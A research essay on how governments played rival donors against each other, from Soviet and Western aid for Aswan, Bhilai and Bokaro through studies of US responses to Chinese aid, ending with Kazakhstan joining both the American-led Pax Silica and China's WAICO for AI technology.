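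The Soviet ambassador had said on 24 July that Moscow would finance the dam if Egypt asked, according to a second *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*, from Byroade. The two governments did not sign an agreement until 27 December 1958. The University of Exeter's *An Egyptian-Soviet Agreement about the Aswan Dam Construction* (1959) contains a translation. The Soviet Union lent up to 400 million roubles, about $100 million, at 2.5 per cent interest. Egypt would repay it in 12 annual instalments, starting no later than January 1964, and would cover any excess Soviet costs with its own goods. The loan paid for only about a quarter of the foreign currency the whole dam needed.

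In early 1960, soon after work began on the Aswan High Dam, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to help with the second stage on the same terms as the first. This loan of $216 million brought Soviet lending for the dam to $316 million. Egypt had to repay all of it, whereas the West had once been ready to give Egypt a large part of what it needed. Work on the dam began about four years after the Western offer, and the project forced more than 100,000 people to move. Soviet drills broke on the granite at Aswan, and Soviet engineers had to buy American drilling equipment and trucks.

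Egypt kept receiving Western aid after it turned to Moscow. The CIA (1972) calculated that before 1967, Western countries provided about 70 per cent of Egypt's development money from foreign governments, and the Soviet Union about a quarter. But at the end of 1971, Egypt owed Moscow almost $1.5 billion for military and economic aid. From 1970, it was paying Moscow more each year than it received in new Soviet economic aid. In 1970, it drew $45 million and repaid $65 million.

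The CIA thought Egypt could manage without Soviet economic aid, since Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Libya had become more important donors. It thought losing Soviet trade would hurt much more. The Soviet Union bought almost 40 per cent of Egypt's cotton, as well as manufactured goods that Egypt could hardly sell elsewhere. Egypt's air force also relied on Soviet jet fuel.

### India's steel plants

India's five-year plan for 1956 to 1961 depended on heavy industry, and the government wanted to own the new steel plants. It approached Japan and West Germany before it turned to the Soviet Union. In 1955, Moscow agreed to help build a plant at Bhilai, in central India, with a loan of about $136 million at 2.5 per cent over 12 years. West German firms built another at Rourkela and a British consortium built a third at Durgapur, so engineers from rival blocs were soon building steel plants in India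 at the same time.

The Bhilai agreement surprised Washington and led it to increase its aid to India, according to Brookings' *Aid wars*, a summary of historian David Engerman's *The Price of Aid* (2018). India also needed more aid urgently because the plan required so many imports that the country's foreign currency reserves collapsed. In 1958, the World Bank brought India's main Western lenders and Japan together in a consortium, which promised about $350 million. The United States didn't want India to fail while communist China grew, so it would have had a reason to help even without the Soviet steel plant.

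Indian officials also used their dealings with the superpowers against their colleagues. Homi Bhabha, the head of the atomic energy programme, could bypass the cabinet and the Planning Commission by dealing directly with both governments, and he hosted delegations from both in February 1960. P. C. Mahalanobis, a statistician who helped design the five-year plan, courted both sides to support his own institute and his ideas about industry. A foreign offer could therefore strengthen one Indian faction without strengthening India as a whole.

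Soviet aid suited India's plans because it paid for particular projects, as ThePrint noted in a review of Engerman's book. The CIA's *Soviet Bloc Aid to Underdeveloped Countries in the Field of Electric Power* reported that India expected Soviet-bloc help with a third of the 7,000 megawatts it planned to add between 1961 and 1966. American officials were less comfortable than Soviet officials with state-owned industry, and this affected India's request for a fourth large steel plant, at Bokaro in the east.

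India first asked the United States to finance Bokaro. President John F. Kennedy supported the idea, and a team from US Steel studied the project. The first stage would have required about $500 million in foreign currency. But in March 1963, a committee under General Lucius Clay advised against aid to state enterprises that competed with private firms, and the House of Representatives voted that summer to block the money. Nehru withdrew the request rather than embarrass Kennedy.

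Moscow took over the project and in January 1965 agreed to lend about $211 million on the same terms as for Bhilai. India got its plant, although production didn't begin until 1972. The Soviet side insisted on doing the design and pushed aside Dastur and Company, the Indian firm that had prepared the project. With the Americans gone, India had little chance of resisting. India could turn to a second lender after the first refused, but it could not make the two compete over the terms.

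### Food released month by month

Food gave the United States much more control. Under Public Law 480, passed in 1954, Washington sold surplus grain to poor countries for their own currencies, so India could import American wheat without spending dollars. In 1960, the two governments agreed on 17 million tons of grain over four years. Brookings attributes American generosity partly to overproduction at home, so not all of this food should be counted as a reward for India's ties with Moscow.

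The last long-term agreement ran out in 1965, and President Lyndon Johnson refused to replace it. He approved shipments for a month or two at a time, often deciding personally when the ships could sail. The monsoon failed that year and again in 1966, and Indian officials sometimes did not know whether enough grain would arrive to keep the ration shops supplied.

Johnson wanted India to invest more in farming. In November 1965, India's food minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, agreed in Rome to increase spending on agriculture, fertiliser and new seeds. The United States and the World Bank also pressed India to devalue the rupee, which it did in June 1966. Johnson resented India's criticism of the war in Vietnam and delayed food shipments that autumn after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi joined Soviet leaders in calling for an end to American bombing.

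A bad harvest in 1963 had forced the Soviet Union to buy grain abroad, leaving it with almost no food to offer India. India therefore could not use its friendship with Moscow to get better terms on food from Washington. American surpluses were also shrinking, so Washington had less need to get rid of its wheat.

But Johnson did not get everything he wanted. India continued to criticise the war, and the United States still sent it around a fifth of the American wheat crop in 1966. Subramaniam had wanted the farm reforms himself and used American pressure to overcome opposition in the cabinet. The devaluation hurt the government more, because it was unpopular and the extra aid that donors had promised in return soon fell short.

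The United States stopped military supplies to both India and Pakistan when they went to war in 1965. The Soviet Union was already selling India combat aircraft and soon became its main arms supplier. India had avoided relying on the West, but by the later years of the Cold War Soviet technology was falling behind and India's forces had few alternatives.

### Afghanistan's roads and arms

Mohammed Daoud, Afghanistan's prime minister from 1953 to 1963, had a weaker position than Nehru or Nasser. His country was poor and landlocked, with the Soviet Union to the north. Most of its trade passed through Pakistan, with which it had a border dispute. Daoud asked the United States for weapons, but Washington had just made Pakistan an ally and turned him down in 1954. When Pakistan closed the border the next year, Afghanistan had to send more of its trade through the Soviet Union.

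Khrushchev visited Kabul in December 1955 and announced a loan of $100 million at 2 per cent over 30 years. The terms were almost identical to those Time had reported for Aswan two months earlier, which makes that report more believable. Afghanistan also began to buy Soviet-bloc arms in 1956.

The United States responded with more economic aid. It had already lent money for dams and canals in the southern Helmand valley, where an American company had worked since 1946. It now paid for an airport at Kandahar and a modern road from there to Kabul. Soviet engineers paved streets in the capital, built an air base at Bagram and dug a road tunnel through the mountains at Salang. Daoud reportedly liked to say he was happiest lighting American cigarettes with Soviet matches. Afghanistan ended up with a road network that probably neither superpower would have financed alone.

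Some of the projects served the donors better than the Afghans. The Americans designed Kandahar airport as a refuelling stop on long-distance routes, but jets soon made such stops unnecessary. In parts of the Helmand valley, irrigation brought salt to the surface and damaged the soil. The Salang tunnel shortened the route between Kabul and the Soviet border for lorries, and Soviet troops later used it too.

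The most serious harm to Afghanistan came through its army. Washington had refused to compete with Moscow over military aid, so thousands of Afghan officers trained in the Soviet Union. Some of them helped Daoud overthrow the king in 1973. He then tried to depend less on Moscow by seeking money from Iran and Arab states, but little arrived. In April 1978, communist officers killed him and seized power, and Soviet forces invaded in December 1979. Competition over economic aid had not protected Afghanistan, because only the Soviet Union was supplying its army.

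### Indonesia wins territory and loses its balance

President Sukarno of Indonesia wanted West New Guinea, which the Netherlands had kept when Indonesia became independent. The Soviet Union lent Indonesia $100 million in 1956 and, from 1960, several hundred million dollars more for arms. Soviet ships and aircraft made Sukarno's threat to invade the territory more believable.

In 1958, the CIA secretly supplied rebels against Sukarno's government. When the rebels failed, the United States began cultivating the Indonesian army. *Neutralism And Nonalignment* describes American aid to the army as balancing Soviet aid to the air force, so each superpower was building a relationship with a different branch of the Indonesian military.

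In 1962, the Kennedy administration pressed the Dutch to give up West New Guinea, largely because it feared a war would push Indonesia towards Moscow. The Netherlands agreed to a transfer that August. This is one of the clearest Cold War cases of a state successfully playing the superpowers against each other, since the United States had earlier avoided taking sides against its Dutch ally. The territory's people, however, had no real vote on the transfer, and the consultation Indonesia held in 1969 involved only about 1,000 selected representatives.

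Sukarno then went too far with his campaign against the new state of Malaysia. He lost most of his American aid over it, and in March 1964 he publicly told the United States to go to hell with its aid. In October 1965, the army took advantage of a failed coup to destroy the Indonesian Communist Party, killing at least half a million people. General Suharto gradually took power with American support. He inherited more than $2 billion in foreign debt, nearly half of it owed to the Soviet Union, and had to negotiate with all of Indonesia's creditors.

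Moscow could also withdraw an offer. In 1956, it promised Yugoslavia credits of about $285 million, mostly for an aluminium plant, as part of a reconciliation with Tito. It suspended them in 1958 after an ideological quarrel. Tito survived this more easily than Sukarno survived the loss of American help, because he controlled his own army and still received Western aid.

### How much room the rivalry gave

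Historians disagree about how far smaller states could shape these bargains. Crump and Erlandsson, in *Margins for Manoeuvre in Cold War Europe*, argue that being between the superpowers often gave smaller European states opportunities as well as constraints. Nageswaran (2019), in *Book Review*, asks whether non-alignment won India better aid or made independent development harder. According to Brookings' summary of Engerman, donors gained considerable influence over India, and the country's economy did not improve significantly.

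That conclusion does not settle whether India gained from the rivalry. A single donor might have demanded just as much and built fewer steel plants. The loan terms provide a more direct comparison:

| Offer | Loan | Interest | Repayment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet offer for Aswan, October 1955, as reported | $300 million | 2% | 30 years | No agreement |
| World Bank offer for Aswan, December 1955 | $200 million, with grants from others | 5% | 40 years | Withdrawn in 1956 |
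| Soviet loan for Bhilai, 1955 | $136 million | 2.5% | 12 years | Plant built |
| Soviet loan to Afghanistan, December 1955 | $100 million | 2% | 30 years | Projects built |
| Soviet loan for Aswan, first stage, 1958 | $100 million | 2.5% | 12 years | Dam built |
| Soviet loan for Bokaro, 1965 | $211 million | 2.5% | 12 years | Plant built |

The Soviet loan for Aswan in 1958 looks much worse than the offer reported in 1955. For each $100 million borrowed, Egypt would have paid about $9.7 million a year instead of $4.5 million, though for far fewer years. The 1958 terms, 2.5 per cent over 12 years, were probably Moscow's usual ones, which it improved only in exceptional cases. India got the same terms for Bhilai while West German and British firms were working on the other plants, so the West's departure probably doesn't explain Egypt's higher payments.

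The rivalry therefore affected whether a project found a lender more than it affected the interest rate. It also helped these states avoid the conditions they disliked most. Nasser never had to accept the World Bank's supervision, and India built state-owned steel plants that the US Congress would not finance. For countries that had recently been colonies, this independence could be worth more than a cheaper Western loan.

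The superpowers limited this freedom because they decided what to offer and could change their minds. American alliances with Pakistan and other countries ruled out some arms sales. Congress could cancel a bargain that the president wanted, as it did with Bokaro. A superpower that lost patience with a government could seek allies in that country's army. A government that had split its contracts between the two blocs might still depend on only one of them for officer training, spare parts or grain.

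Some of these limits also came from the leaders' own choices about how far to exploit the rivalry. Nasser might have secured the Western money if he had accepted the December terms at once, before Congress turned against him. He would still have faced annual votes in Washington, and Byroade thought Nasser doubted that the Americans would ever finish the dam. A more cautious Sukarno might have kept both of his patrons.

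### Détente and the end of the Cold War

In the late 1960s and 1970s, Washington and Moscow moved towards détente, a relaxation of tensions that included arms control agreements and more trade. They still competed in poorer countries, but a neutral government's friendship mattered less to them. The United States opened relations with China in 1971 and 1972, which also reduced India's value as a democratic counterweight to Beijing. The American tilt towards Pakistan during the 1971 crisis pushed India closer to Moscow, and the two signed a friendship treaty that August.

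The non-aligned movement became less balanced too. Lorenz Lüthi's chapter *Non-Alignment* (2020) describes how the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 drew Egypt, a founding member, into a conflict in which the superpowers backed opposing sides. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 discouraged Tito from closer cooperation with the socialist states, but the movement increasingly sided with them in the early 1970s, partly because of the war in Indochina. Lüthi argues that this shift undermined the movement's purpose in the long run. The shift also made members' threat to move closer to Moscow less useful, since many already seemed to have done so.

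Egypt bargained differently, by changing sides. President Anwar Sadat expelled most of the Soviet military advisers in July 1972, then worked with Washington after the 1973 war with Israel. By making peace with Israel in 1979, Egypt secured billions of dollars in American aid. But Sadat could change sides only once, and Egypt then depended on American weapons as it had on Soviet ones.

The Soviet Union cut its foreign aid as its economy failed, then dissolved in December 1991. Afghanistan's communist government, which depended on Soviet supplies, fell the following April. India lost its main arms supplier and a large trading partner just as it was running out of foreign currency. It had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund and open its economy, and it could no longer turn to Moscow when Western lenders set conditions.

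A few states still did well with only one superpower left. Egypt sent troops to the American-led coalition against Iraq in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The United States cancelled nearly $7 billion of Egypt's military debt, and Western governments agreed to reduce much of the rest.

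## Measured effects of donor rivalry on aid and conditions

Historians tend to write about Egypt and India because their bargaining with donors was visible. Statistical studies can test whether rivalry also helped the many governments whose dealings with donors attracted less attention. A government might get more money, easier conditions, or better results for its people, and could get one of these without the others, but most of the research is about money.

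### Western aid budgets during the Cold War

Total Western aid fell sharply in the 1990s, soon after the Soviet bloc collapsed. Boschini and Olofsgård (2005), in *Foreign Aid*, studied 17 Western donors from 1970 to 1997 to see whether the two were connected. They measured the communist threat by the military spending of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and from 1990 by Russia's alone. They controlled for each donor's income, population, unemployment, budget balance and previous year's aid.

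A stronger Soviet military could have led donors to spend more on buying friends or to move money from aid to their own armed forces. In the statistical model with the most control variables, a 10 per cent rise in Warsaw Pact military spending was associated with about 6 per cent more aid. In the 1990s, the effect was practically zero.

The size of the Cold War effect is uncertain. When Boschini and Olofsgård used the US government's estimates of Soviet-bloc spending instead of those from a Stockholm research institute, their estimate rose from 6 to 15 per cent. The effect was strong for the United States, but Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden showed no clear response. Because the threat in any year was the same for all 17 donors, some other worldwide change around 1990 could explain part of the pattern. The result weakened but did not disappear when Boschini and Olofsgård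 added measures of the world economy.

This is decent evidence that fear of the Soviet Union enlarged Western aid budgets, but weaker evidence of which countries received the extra money. The 2005 paper found that countries receiving American military aid also got more development aid from Western donors as a group in the 1970s and 1980s, but not in the early 1990s. However, French aid favoured these countries even more after the Cold War. In the version published two years later, Boschini and Olofsgård (2007) found no robust effect on how donors divided their aid.

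*Foreign Aid and International Support as a Gift Exchange* (Lundborg 1998) used data from 1948 to 1979 and found that both superpowers gave aid to win political support, and that recipients gave support to win aid. This looks more like bargaining than a donor's response to a military threat does. But when aid and support rise together, it is hard to tell whether the recipient demanded aid in return for its support or the donor simply rewarded a friendly government.

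In *Foreign aid and voting in the UN general assembly, 1967—1976*, Rai found that American aid worked better as an inducement, and Soviet aid as a reward or punishment. Rai relied on simple correlations, so the evidence for this difference is only suggestive.

Much of this research does not cover the years when India got its steel plant at Bhilai and Egypt got its dam. Lee (2022), in *Foreign Aid, Development, and US Strategic Interests in the Cold War*, points out that most findings about American aid to allies rely on data from the 1970s onwards. Lee argues that before then, Washington used aid to develop its allies' economies so that they could resist communism. Boschini and Olofsgård's data also start in 1970, as détente was beginning, so their estimates may not apply to the earlier period.

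### American responses to Chinese aid

China's rise as a donor provides a more recent test. Caiazzo and colleagues compared Chinese and American aid to individual countries from 2000 to 2019, using data on about 16,000 Chinese development projects and 26,000 American ones. Chinese commitments grew by about 11 per cent a year and American commitments by about 5 per cent.

Caiazzo and colleagues found no link between Chinese and American aid once they controlled for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries in a given year. Without those controls, countries that received more Chinese aid also tended to receive more American aid, but both donors may have been responding to the same poverty, war or earthquake.

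To test whether Chinese aid caused any of the American aid, they needed changes in Chinese aid that had nothing to do with the recipient, and they found them in Chinese industrial output. China often makes more steel, iron, aluminium, cement and glass than it needs, and building projects abroad use up some of the surplus. When output of these materials rises above its trend, Chinese aid tends to rise the following year. Countries that recognise Taiwan get less of the increase, because Beijing regards recognition as a rejection of its claim to the island.

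Caiazzo and colleagues therefore multiplied the previous year's surplus by the share of years in which a country did not recognise Taiwan. They used the product as an instrument, to predict a part of Chinese aid that should not depend on, for example, a drought in the recipient country. They then estimated how American aid responded to that part.

They summarise the answer as about 0.33 per cent more American aid for every 1 per cent more Chinese aid, although their main estimate is slightly lower:

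| Version of the estimate | Change in US aid for 1% more Chinese aid |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison, without the instrument | 0.00% |
| Main estimate | 0.30% |
| After removing the effect of world prices and industrial output | 0.31% |
| Counting only Chinese grants and cheap loans | 0.33% |
| Using three-year averages of aid | 0.33% |
| Recognition of Taiwan measured from 1995 to 2005 | 0.37% |
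| Adding trade, IMF lending and UN votes as controls | 0.37% |

The estimates that use the instrument are similar but imprecise. If Chinese aid had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least as far from zero as the main one about 8 per cent of the time. The main estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.63. By a common rule of thumb, the instrument is barely strong enough for the main estimate and too weak for the two highest.

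The percentages are also hard to convert into dollars. Caiazzo and colleagues add one dollar to every amount before taking logarithms, which keeps country-years with no aid in the data. Going from no Chinese aid to even a small grant then counts as a huge percentage increase, so the estimate mixes the decision to give any aid with the decision to give more.

The result applies mainly to countries where recognition of Taiwan was in dispute. Fifteen countries changed their position during the period, and fourteen of them, including Costa Rica, Senegal and Malawi, stopped recognising Taiwan. These cases are useful for studying rivalry because the countries' allegiance was open to change. Chinese aid to the fourteen rose in the years before they switched, while American aid stayed roughly flat. These are simple averages for a small group, but they give little sign that the United States tried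 to outbid China for recognition itself.

### Where the response is larger

Caiazzo and colleagues found a stronger American response in countries that bought a lot of American goods, hosted a large share of the US troops in their region, or often voted with the United States at the UN. The differences were modest. For countries with many US troops, the response was about 0.34 per cent instead of 0.27. Countries that mainly sold goods to the United States got no stronger response.

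In the bidding example, a power gave less to its known friends. The United States seems to do the opposite, probably because it has more to lose in friendly countries. It may worry about Chinese influence there even if their governments never threaten to leave the American side.

Caiazzo and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that, after Xi Jinping became leader of the Chinese Communist Party in 2012, American aid responded more strongly when the United States and China disagreed more at the UN. They found no such pattern before then.

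An average response can hide many countries where donors did not react to each other. *Strategic Foreign Aid*, a preliminary draft by Gibilisco, Kenkel and colleagues (2025), models aid as a contest in which each donor also has its own reasons to give. It estimates that the rival's aid had no effect on the donor's own aid in just over half of the American observations and more than three-quarters of the Chinese ones. Where there was an effect, the United States was much more likely to increase its aid after a Chinese increase than to reduce it, while China was slightly more likely to reduce its aid after an American increase than to increase it. A government with a generous American offer may therefore find it hard to get a better one from Beijing.

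They also calculated how much aid would change if neither donor cared about the other. The largest average effect for a recipient was about $10 million a year, which is a quarter of the median annual American donation but small compared with the hundreds of millions that Nasser and Nehru were discussing. Rivalry affected aid most when the recipient was holding a national election, so some of the extra aid may have been meant to influence who governed.

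Other studies disagree about whether Western governments respond. Röthel (2025), whose work Caiazzo and colleagues summarise, looked at regions within 157 countries and found that Western donors were more likely to fund places where China had already worked. The United States and Germany responded most. But Humphrey and Michaelowa (2019), in *China in Africa*, found no such response in individual Western governments' infrastructure finance. The World Bank did commit more infrastructure money to countries that China favoured, and the African Development Bank did so to a greater extent. Bunte and Kinne (2025) found that Western governments tended to lend to their allies instead of competing with China for borrowers.

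These results are compatible if the United States responds to China with health or security-related aid and leaves roads and dams to the development banks. The studies also differ in the donors, regions and kinds of finance they compare. A Chinese loan for a power station will not necessarily lead to an American offer for the same one.

The results also do not show that rivalry has increased total American aid. Caiazzo and colleagues compare countries within the same year, so they cannot tell whether Washington gave a country new money or moved it from other countries within a fixed budget.

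### Conditions on Western loans

Many World Bank loans come with conditions, such as reforms to courts or public spending. Maroof's *Assessing the Impact of Chinas Aid on the World Bank Conditionality* describes two ways the Bank might react to a new donor. It could demand more reforms because it fears the borrower is taking on too much debt, or fewer so that the borrower keeps borrowing from it.

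Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, found the second reaction in data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013. Each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid went with 15 per cent fewer conditions on World Bank loans, so a loan that would have had 20 conditions would have 17. Money from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had a similar effect for better-off borrowers, but only until about 2000.

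Counting conditions is a crude way to measure how strict a loan is, since one demand to reform the courts may be harder to meet than five demands for reports. In *Negotiating over Transparency*, McLean reports that Clark and Dolan found no effect of Chinese aid on the strictness of the Bank's conditions. McLean argues that earlier work did not consider whether the borrower could credibly turn to China or which conditions it most wanted to avoid.

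McLean judges the credibility of a switch by how much Chinese aid a country already receives and how closely it shares China's foreign policy positions. Countries that scored higher accepted fewer conditions overall, and fewer on politically sensitive matters such as access to justice and government transparency. The correlation alone cannot show why. The Bank may have believed that these governments had a real alternative. Or governments close to China may also be the most opposed to such reforms, and the Bank may have learned that asking for them was futile.

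The Bank also seems to have moved more of its lending towards infrastructure in countries that received more Chinese finance. Caiazzo and colleagues report this finding from Zeitz's *Emulate or Differentiate?* (2021). The shift could help a government that wanted a railway more than administrative reform.

Governments can also accept conditions and then ignore them. Caiazzo and colleagues cite Watkins (2022), *Undermining Conditionality?*, which found that Chinese assistance reduced compliance with World Bank project agreements in sub-Saharan Africa. Counts of conditions don't capture this effect, because the written terms are just as strict.

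Rivalry could already weaken the enforcement of aid conditions during the Cold War. In *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, Dunning (2004) re-examined an earlier finding that aid slightly improved democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997, and found that it held only for the years after the Cold War. He attributes the change to the loss of the Soviet Union as an alternative, which made Western threats to withhold aid believable.

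Dunning's evidence for this is indirect because he measured democracy rather than the conditions themselves. Protests against one-party rule and other changes in the early 1990s also pushed African governments towards elections. But Watkins's result, from a period when China was the alternative donor, fits the same explanation.

### Results for the recipients

Escaping a transparency condition benefits a president, but the public may lose a way to find out where the money went. Bermeo examined aid and democratic change from 1973 to 2010 and found that, on average, aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold War. Afterwards, autocracies of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change. If rivalry between the United States and China makes more autocracies strategically important, more of them may be able to use aid this way.

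The economic evidence is less direct. Castañeda Dower, Gokmen and colleagues asked in *Did the Cold War Produce Development Clusters in Africa?* (2021) whether siding with one bloc had lasting effects. They used characteristics such as borders, language, religion and colonial history, rather than leaders' declared loyalties, which often changed, to calculate the most stable division of Africa into two blocs. They then used UN votes to decide which bloc was closer to the United States.

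Average income from 1990 to 2016 did not differ clearly between the two groups. The Western-leaning countries had more inequality, wider use of banks, higher literacy and less access to electricity. Castañeda Dower and colleagues are cautious about attributing these differences to alignment, because countries that ended up in the same bloc already had much in common.

This comparison doesn't show whether governments that dealt with both sides did better than governments that chose one. To answer that, researchers would need to know what each country would have received without the rivalry and how it would have used it. Caiazzo and colleagues leave the question of how competition affects recipients to future work.

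### Bargaining and automatic responses

None of these studies covers the negotiations themselves, so they cannot show that recipients got better offers by playing donors against each other. For example, an American ambassador might notice a new Chinese port and ask Washington for more aid before the host government has said anything. The government would then benefit from the rivalry without bargaining.

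Caiazzo and colleagues use increases in Chinese aid that come from surplus steel and cement, and not from anything the recipient did. This makes their estimate more convincing but bargaining harder to see, because the recipient might then have used the Chinese money to demand more from Washington, or Washington might have acted by itself. They also acknowledge that some of the pattern could come from shared needs or from the two donors supporting the same goals.

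McLean's findings come closer to showing bargaining because they concern terms that governments negotiate with the Bank, but they cover only the final conditions, not the offers that preceded them. The diplomatic records from Aswan and Bokaro are better evidence of how a particular government used a rival's offer, although they cannot show how often this worked.

### The American aid cuts of 2025

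President Trump froze most American foreign aid in January 2025. By March, the administration had cancelled more than 80 per cent of USAID's programmes, and the agency closed in July. Countries lost American aid whether or not China was active in them.

Caiazzo and colleagues' data end in 2019, so they don't show whether the American response to China survived the cuts. Washington might still send a larger share of the remaining money to countries where China is active. But a larger share of a much smaller budget may be less money, so a government that had relied on American health programmes could be much worse off.

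American officials were describing China as their country's main rival, which gave the United States a strong reason to compete, but a president who disliked foreign aid still made the cuts. This is a serious problem for any third state planning to rely on the average response from earlier years, especially if China also cuts its aid to most countries, as Meyer and Wesseler's model predicts.

### From aid to AI

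The aid data mostly leave out the countries that would matter most in an agreement on frontier AI. They cover low- and middle-income countries, so France, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates do not appear as recipients. Richer governments need aid less, and Washington may value their cooperation for reasons largely unrelated to China.

AI offers also involve more than money. A donor can increase a grant a little at a time, but an export licence for advanced chips may depend on security rules that officials refuse to relax. China may also want to make a competing offer but lack enough good chips to export. American and Chinese AI offers are still too new and too few for a study like Caiazzo and colleagues', so the best evidence comes from individual deals.

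## Hedging between American and Chinese AI offers

Kazakhstan has gone further than most third states in accepting AI offers from both the United States and China. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed an American-led declaration in Washington in June 2026. Three weeks later, in Shanghai, Kazakhstan became a founding member of an organisation China had initiated. Several governments in Southeast Asia and the Gulf also deal with both sides, but they mostly buy different things from each. It is hard to find a deal that Washington or Beijing improved because of the other's offer.

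### What each holder offers

The American offer begins with advanced AI chips. Exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell them to many countries, including Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Officials can set conditions on where the chips go and who uses them. American companies also rent out cloud computing and sell online access to the leading models.

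American policy on access has been unstable. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most countries, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Washington's later promise to give trusted partners access as a complete reversal. But partners can't count on that promise. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led grouping, in June 2026 while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

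The Chinese offer is cheaper, and a government that uses open-weight models can keep running them without anyone's permission. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that "good enough" Chinese systems could become the default in much of the developing world. The app from the Chinese company DeepSeek was the most downloaded in 140 markets in the weeks after its release. Chinese companies also offer models in local languages and build cloud infrastructure abroad.

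Beijing also offers public money for AI projects. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) cites a count by AidData, an American research lab, which found Chinese state grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana and Bangladesh are among the top recipients. The count covers any project that uses or enables AI, so it gives little indication of how many of these countries have received substantial computing power.

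China is weaker in the most advanced chips, and its openness may not last. In August 2026, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, Martina (2026) reported for Reuters in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*.

The two offers fit together well. A ministry can run a Chinese model on American chips in a data centre with Chinese network equipment. This is convenient for the buyer but gives it little bargaining power.

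### Pax Silica and WAICO

Pax Silica covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026, including India, the UAE and Kazakhstan. A looser group of 35 had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which expresses a shared vision with the United States but commits them to very little.

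The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and non-binding. Signatories say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but name no quantities, prices or dates. They also intend to reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers, act against unfair trade practices and cooperate in protecting sensitive technology. China is the obvious target, though the text does not name it. No clause forbids signatories from joining other organisations.

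Members of Pax Silica get access to shared investment opportunities and what the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes as "concierge" help in buying American AI products. However, foreign companies appear ineligible to join the consortia that will sell complete American AI packages abroad, so a partner with its own AI firms gains less than it might have hoped. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges that critics have called the grouping unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best placed of its kind.

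WAICO, which China initiated, is a more conventional international body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, its future headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include ten African and twelve Asian states, along with Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may join, and the Council can admit observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

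According to a summary by RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different AI systems work together and support open-source development. These functions do not include buying Chinese equipment or leaving other groups. Members gain a say in standards, and perhaps easier access to Chinese technology. Milev (2026) argues in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. If so, China could benefit from a country's membership without selling it anything.

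On paper, a government can keep every promise in both texts at once. The conflict comes from how Washington has chosen to interpret them.

### Kazakhstan's two partnerships

Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and its governments have tried to diversify the economy for decades. AI became a national project in 2025. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev set up an AI council in May and an AI ministry under a deputy prime minister in September, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. The government wants AI to improve public services and the economy, and to become an export industry. Kazakhstan has cheap electricity and large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, but it makes neither advanced chips nor frontier models.

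Most of the AI equipment that Kazakhstan has publicly identified is American. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips. The first was late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence, and its long-standing ties with China did not prevent the delay. Kazakhstan's two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are adapted from open-weight models made by the American company Meta.

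The largest project is still mostly a plan. In June 2026, the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer that works with Nvidia, to build a "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. Madiyev says it will have 100,000 advanced chips and cost $10 billion. Construction has started, and on 2 October the companies signed an initial agreement for a data centre. Madiyev plans to bring 186 megawatts into operation in 2027, which would power roughly 90,000 chips if each needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

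Those chips have not yet arrived, and Kemelova (2026) identifies power and water as local constraints in *Kazakhstan's Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water*. Scher and colleagues' draft restraint agreement would also put a site of this size under monitoring.

China's contribution is less clear. RUSI finds that China supplies parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's AI system. According to local officials cited by Chan and Tang, Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, but this figure covers the whole economy. Kazakhstan also hopes that WAICO will give it a voice in setting AI standards. At the Shanghai AI conference on 17 July, Tokayev sat next to President Xi Jinping and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General.

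Kazakhstan may have received this prominence partly because it had recently joined the American-led Pax Silica, which made it more valuable to Beijing as a founding member than a country with no American alternative. But Kazakhstan is also a large neighbour of China and an important partner in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, so Tokayev might have been given the seat anyway.

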